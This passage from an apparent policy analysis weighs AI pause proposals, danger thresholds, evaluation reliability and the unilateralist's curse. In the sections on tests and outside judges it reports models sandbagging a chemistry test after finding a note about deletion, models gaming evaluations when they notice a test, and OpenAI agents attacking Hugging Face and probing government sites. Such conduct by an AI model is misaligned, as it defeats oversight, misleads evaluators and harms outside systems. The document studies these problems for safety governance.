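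Other campaigns aim to build public support. Unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Team Human began in the autumn with backing from YouTube creators such as Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *#TeamHuman*, the campaign calls for governments to track AI chips, an international speed limit and a watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. The campaign also supports the 2025 Statement, but people who sign Team Human's own text ask only for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Many supporters of pacing could sign that, so the number of signatures will not show how many people want a ban.

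### Is a pause useful before dangerous systems exist?

Amodei objects that a pause in 2023 would not have helped because researchers had too little to study. He compares the idea to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. The record of earlier safety research partly supports this argument. Before about 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose models to test, and little of the theory they produced has helped with the models developers later built.

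The argument is weaker against the rest of the 2023 letter. Setting up a regulator, writing liability rules and training auditors do not require a dangerous model. More than three years later, no American agency could block a training run. A pause would have given slow institutions time to catch up, though this work did not strictly require one.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can choose the right moment to pause. Suppose a one-year pause in 2023 would have cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a pause just before models became dangerous would cut it by 10 points. If people could pause only once, waiting would be better only if they had more than a 1-in-10 chance of recognising that moment and stopping in time.

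Amodei's change of position supports both sides. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticised people who in 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". By September the attack on Hugging Face had helped to change his mind, so the warning came before any catastrophe, as his approach requires. But he feared that far worse attacks might be possible within 6 to 12 months, which leaves very little time to negotiate a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who leads the British campaign group ControlAI, drew the opposite lesson from such incidents, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

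### Cheating and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban obeyed only by careful countries could give careless ones the lead. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. In a discussion of the post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one reader objected that its argument simply assumed international control to be impossible. Another asked whether world leaders who regard AI as an essential strategic technology were likely to agree to such control.

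Frontier training has some of the features that made earlier bans workable, since it needs large, costly and visible equipment. However, Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. The world has survived those failures, but they think a single superintelligence could be fatal. The draft agreement also leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, so a country that abandoned the agreement could restart quickly. If the chips and factories were dismantled, restarting would take a decade or more, but most of the benefits that the draft tries to keep would be lost.

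Those benefits may be large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, a 10% chance is an expected loss of 820 million lives, so a ban that removed the whole risk would justify up to 27 years of delay. A ban that cut the risk by only 1 percentage point would justify less than three. Counting future generations or assuming smaller medical benefits from AI would justify a much longer ban. Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt development for decades, which is hard to justify on present lives alone unless the risk is high and the ban removes most of it.

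### What would count as proof

Testing cannot prove that a superintelligence would never cause a catastrophe, and nobody can test one without first building it. A ban "until it is shown to be safe" therefore has to specify how much doubt is acceptable and who judges the evidence. The ban would be permanent if it required complete certainty, and it would have little effect if a developer's own confidence were enough to lift it.

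The standard in the 2023 letter, "beyond a reasonable doubt", comes from criminal trials, where a judge or jury decides whether the evidence meets it. The letter called for independent experts to oversee the protocols but gave nobody the power to decide whether the standard had been met. The 2025 Statement relies on scientific consensus, without specifying which scientists count or how many may disagree. Many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. The second condition, public support, is easier to measure, but it shows whether people accept a risk rather than how large the risk is. A superintelligence built in one country could endanger people everywhere, so it also matters which countries' publics are asked.

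Scher and colleagues offer more specific conditions, though they leave the details open:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single, globally monitored project carries out the development with due caution.

The first condition is the most useful because a track record can be checked, but establishing one takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails less than 1% of the time, researchers need about 300 independent trials without a failure. Those trials would all involve weaker systems, and the authors expect more capable systems to pose harder problems.

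Suppose governments would accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. A safety argument with a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong, and a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, would reach that maximum even if it put the risk at zero. The letter, the Statement and the draft agreement don't set a maximum acceptable risk. Permanently relaxing the draft's restrictions would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force because it doubted the evidence or because it was behind in AI.

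## What the cases share, and what happens when the danger threshold is uncertain

The table sets out the main cases by the four parts of a rule, and adds what happened.

| Case | Trigger | Safeguard | Judge | Consequence if the safeguard is missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–46 | A physicist's question about the bomb | A calculation with a large margin | The project's own physicists | None written down | The test went ahead and the air did not ignite |
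| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | The type of experiment | Containment matched to estimated risk | Scientists, then the NIH | No experiment, or loss of a grant | The pause held, and the NIH later loosened the rules |
| Enhanced pathogens, from 2012 | The expected result of an experiment | Review and containment; since 2026, not doing the most dangerous work | Funding agencies, then an independent board | Loss of federal money | Projects stopped, while the wording stayed in dispute |
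| Mirror life, from 2024 | Any attempt to create it | Convincing evidence that it is safe | Not settled | No American federal funding | Nobody is known to be trying |
| Anthropic's policy, from 2023 | Capability evaluations | Classifiers and security | Anthropic | A pause, until February 2026; now mostly a public report | Anthropic applied ASL-3, then dropped the promise to pause |
| OpenAI's framework, from 2023 | High or Critical ability; in practice also incidents | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI | Delayed release or halted training | Halts of days or weeks |
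| EU and American state laws | Computing power, often with company revenue | Risk assessments and published plans | The developer first, then regulators or courts | Fines; in the EU also a recall | Too new to judge |
| Proposed bans on superintelligence | Computing power, or the attempt itself | Strong evidence of safety | Governments, scientists and the public | Prohibition | No country has adopted one |

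Some of these triggers are much easier to check than others. An inspector can find out which virus a laboratory is cloning or how many operations a training run used, but nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it could help make a weapon. However, the easy triggers are only loosely related to the danger. The NIH's 1976 rules delayed experiments that were probably safe, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss some of the most capable models of 2026.

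Biologists also had something easier to contain. They usually knew which organism was in the sealed room, and they could weaken it and measure how often its genes survived outside, so the NIH could set a limit of one in 100 million. An AI developer starts without a list of what its model can do. It has to test for each dangerous ability, and its tests may fail to bring out one the model has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped guide, notes that computer scientists can't yet give the kind of quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

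The cases also differ in who can stop the work. A few public funders pay for much of virology, so the White House could halt 21 projects in 2014 largely through its control of grants. Competing companies in more than one country build frontier models with money from customers and investors. Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026 that these companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race. The voluntary pauses of 1974 and 2012 held while few laboratories were involved and those laboratories lost fairly little by waiting. Two cases can't prove that these conditions made the pauses hold, but Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when neither condition applied.

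### Why tests miss dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to do something, but a model that fails may still be capable of it, because the testers may not have got its best performance. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts. Testers who try 20 times will see only failures 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), while someone who can run the model 500 times will almost certainly succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can also get different results depending on who is on it, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools given to the model. They warn that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

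Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Many are multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right answers through shortcuts without having the skill. Harder tests are more accurate, but they can be hazardous because the model has to attempt something dangerous. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities when the models attacked Hugging Face.

Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

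### Models that notice the test

Some models can detect when someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test and found a note suggesting that developers would delete high-scoring models. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model did the same in a real evaluation, it would look safer than it was.

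Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

Models can also look less safe in tests than in real use, so testers can't correct for this awareness by assuming it always makes models look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was in a test made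 no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its results a lot, with correct and false descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The sentence revealed what the testers were measuring, which may be why it had an effect when simply announcing a test, as Hsu and Arnesen did, had none. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

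These last two studies measured how models tend to behave, whereas most company thresholds concern what models can do. The distinction is becoming less important for safety because, as IAPS points out, once a model clearly has dangerous abilities, whether it would use them matters just as much.

### Gains after training and vague thresholds

A test result can also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including giving a model more computing power while it answers. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without a new pretraining run, and the improvement may never trigger a rule based only on training compute.

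If the threshold is vague, even a perfect measurement would leave room for argument. After the attack on Hugging Face, several safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models appeared to have already reached the Critical level, a rating OpenAI had not given any model (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI's definition of Critical included exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and people could reasonably disagree about whether break-ins at one outside company and in OpenAI's own research network were enough. When the wording allows either answer, the judge effectively sets the threshold after seeing the result, and a judge who would lose from a pause has a reason to set it high.

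### What it means when a model passes

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The test flags 80 of them and clears 20. Of the 900 safe models, it clears 810 and flags 90. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4%.

That is well below the 10% chance before the test, but the overall risk grows as developers release more models. If the test clears twenty models and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.976²⁰, or about 39%.

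A flagged model is dangerous 80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47% of the time, so slightly more than half of all pauses will be false alarms. People who see several false alarms may decide that the rule is too strict, even when it is working as it should.

Changing the assumptions changes the results considerably:

| Assumption | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Chance of at least one miss among twenty cleared | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
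|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.4% | 39% | 47% |
| The test catches only half of the dangerous models | 5.8% | 70% | 36% |
| 30% of models are dangerous | 8.7% | 84% | 77% |
| A stricter pass mark catches 95% of dangerous models but clears only 70% of safe ones | 0.8% | 15% | 26% |
| A model must pass two independent tests, each as good as the original | 0.5% | 10% | 36% |

The second row could describe a test that some models have learned to recognise. The third shows why passing an unchanged test becomes less reassuring as AI advances.

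*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. A cleared model in the original example is safe 97.6% of the time, or about 1.6 nines. To keep the chance that at least one of twenty cleared models is dangerous below 1%, each would need about 3.3 nines, and the test would have to catch 99.6% of dangerous models instead of 80%. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level of reliability is high enough for an existential risk, because it can't be allowed to happen even once, so each added nine is still valuable. This is a good reason to keep improving the tests, but it doesn't settle how long to delay a particular model, because delay has drawbacks too.

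The example is simplified. A dangerous model that passes the test won't necessarily cause a disaster, because other safeguards may hold or nobody may misuse it. Models from one developer also resemble one another, so the test's errors aren't independent. This makes the test more likely to miss none of the twenty, but also more likely to miss several. And nobody knows the true share of models that are dangerous or how many of those real tests catch.

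### Safety margins

One remedy is to require safeguards well before the level at which a model is thought to become dangerous, as the stricter pass mark in the table does. It cuts the chance that at least one of twenty cleared models is dangerous from 39% to 15%. But it also flags 365 of 1,000 models instead of 170, and about three-quarters of the 365 are safe. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged models. Extra monitoring for the 195 additional models may be tolerable, but a long pause for each would be hard to defend.

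A margin also has to be wide enough to last until the next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a margin of six times the effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's own example of normal progress, that margin would last about ten months, much longer than the three months between tests. But progress can be uneven, and a single invention as important as the transformer, which is estimated to have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, would use up the whole margin. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' frameworks differ in the size of these margins and the frequency of testing.

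### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Several developers took a different precaution in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI used the same standard for Astra in 2026.

This standard generally makes uncertainty a reason to apply safeguards. Developers don't have to wait for a long study that may finish after the next model is out. Developers also have less to gain from weak tests, because an inconclusive result triggers the safeguards.

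But the standard needs to define "rule out". Taken literally, it would apply to every capable model, since no test can exclude a danger completely, so it would not separate risky models from the rest. A workable version would state a probability. For example, stricter safeguards could apply unless there is good evidence that the chance of a dangerous ability is below 1%. In the original worked example, even a model that passed would not meet this standard, because it would still have a 2.4% chance of being dangerous.

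So far, companies have mostly used the standard where the safeguards were manageable. If a company had to stop training for a year, it would have a strong incentive to conclude that it could rule out the danger. Companies can also disagree about what uncertainty requires. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

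### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Requiring a safety case goes further than the "cannot rule out" standard, because a developer with inconclusive evidence has to stop instead of adding safeguards and carrying on. The quality of the evidence then matters a great deal. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, offers a ranking of it. In shortened form, the ranking by Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, runs from best to worst:

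- a mathematical proof that the danger is impossible;
- a solid theory that allows precise estimates of the risk;
- a safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests;
- extensive tests that try to show dangerous abilities and fail;
- dangerous behaviour that the developers understand and have fixed at its cause;
- dangerous behaviour that they have only patched;
- an argument with serious holes, or one that no independent person has checked;
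- "vibes", meaning a general impression that the system is fine.

The calculation about the atmosphere belongs near the top because the physicists had a theory of how nuclei lose and gain energy. Saunders thinks AI can't currently reach the first two levels. He considers the sixth unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, since developers who don't understand a fault can't know how many similar ones remain.

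Requiring a safety case has drawbacks. Careful documentation takes time, which burdens small companies more than large ones. The developer also knows the most about the system and can choose which evidence to present. It may keep rewriting the argument until someone accepts it, which would make the final version look stronger than it is. The argument may also be wrong, so Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments applies here too.

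If the burden of proof is too heavy, no developer will meet it. Saunders therefore accepts weighing risks against benefits if the benefits are much larger, perhaps by a factor of ten, and independent people review both. The factor of ten is a rough guess, but some margin makes sense. If a developer estimates benefits at 1.1 times the expected harm, an error of just over 10% reverses the answer.

### Outside judges

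An outside judge removes one reason to misread a test's result, but doesn't make the test more accurate. Saunders was uneasy that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the company's own safety group. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

The US government has come close to playing this role. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about cyberattacks. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. So a government can delay a leading model without ending a company's business, but such requests give outsiders no published standard to check.

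Outsiders can also notice what a company has missed or not yet confirmed. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the evaluation group Transluce said in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

In the last row of the earlier table, requiring models to pass two independent tests cuts the chance of at least one miss among twenty models from 39% to 10%. This gain depends on the tests failing for different reasons. If the outside judge repeats the company's test, or the model recognises both as tests, the second adds little. Outsiders therefore need enough access to design their own tests, which increases the risk of leaks and takes more of the developer's time. Outsiders also have their own interests. A government may favour a national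 champion, and a regulator may block too much because people blame it for disasters but rarely for delays.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can each go ahead alone, careful judgement by most of them isn't enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people all want what is best for everyone, and any of them could carry out a project alone. Each estimates its value with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, one person who is too optimistic is enough to harm everyone. In 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

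Let p be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful project to be good. With N people who judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the paper's example, the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so p, the chance that any one person goes ahead, is about 16%. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

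The opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block a project, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. Then the most pessimistic member decides. Comparing a harmful project worth −1 with a useful one worth +1, and using the same errors, gives these results for a group of five:

| Rule for going ahead | Harmful project goes ahead | Group blocks the useful project |
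|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote makes few errors of either kind. If the harm would be permanent and the benefit could wait, requiring four votes is a sensible compromise. This is a reason to decide jointly rather than let each company judge for itself. It also points to a weakness in the draft treaty on superintelligence, which would let either the United States or China keep the restrictions in place indefinitely.

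The table is too optimistic about AI because it assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research, hire from the same pool and use similar tests, so five developers' judgments provide less information than five independent ones. The paper also assumes that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. AI companies disagree, since each tends to think the world would be safer if it led. They also profit from going ahead, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how competition adds to the pressure to do so.

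People can reduce the curse without a vote if each requires a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. For projects whose values average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. With four people, that cuts the chance of carrying out the harmful project from 50% to about 9%, while the useful project still goes ahead 94% of the time. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse affects people who take their own estimate at face value, and that rational people can allow for it. But a company that is this cautious may lose business to a less careful rival.

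Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something. The warning is fair, because a rule against acting alone could also silence people who warn of a danger, as Pollack did alone when he telephoned Berg in 1971. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether a magazine was wrong to publish the workings of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, which is one of their own examples. The case for a shared decision is strongest for actions that others can't undo. Raising an alarm is seldom irreversible, unless it reveals how to do the damage.

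### Collingridge's dilemma

The curse concerns who should decide, but in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem about when to decide. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

AI fits this description well. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and add that the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. A few models also support services in health care, finance and education, so withdrawing a faulty one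 could disrupt all those services.

Acting early isn't automatically better, because a government may lock in a useless rule. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. For AI, that would mean starting with measures that are useful even if the feared danger never appears, such as working shutdown mechanisms, incident reports, trained auditors and records of where the largest clusters of chips are. These measures keep a later halt possible even if nobody knows the threshold now. Irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, should require stronger evidence than a release that the developer can withdraw. Mirror life is the rare case where a complete ban on creation would cause little disruption this early, because no industry depends on it.

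Biologists took much the same approach in 1974, before Collingridge described it, when they paused a few experiments until a meeting could review the hazards. But rules that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken, and Anthropic twice relaxed a requirement just as it was about to apply. The NIH also loosened its rules, but unlike a company, it wasn't selling what the rules covered. If early rules have to be provisional, the power to revise them should belong to someone who doesn't profit from weakening them.
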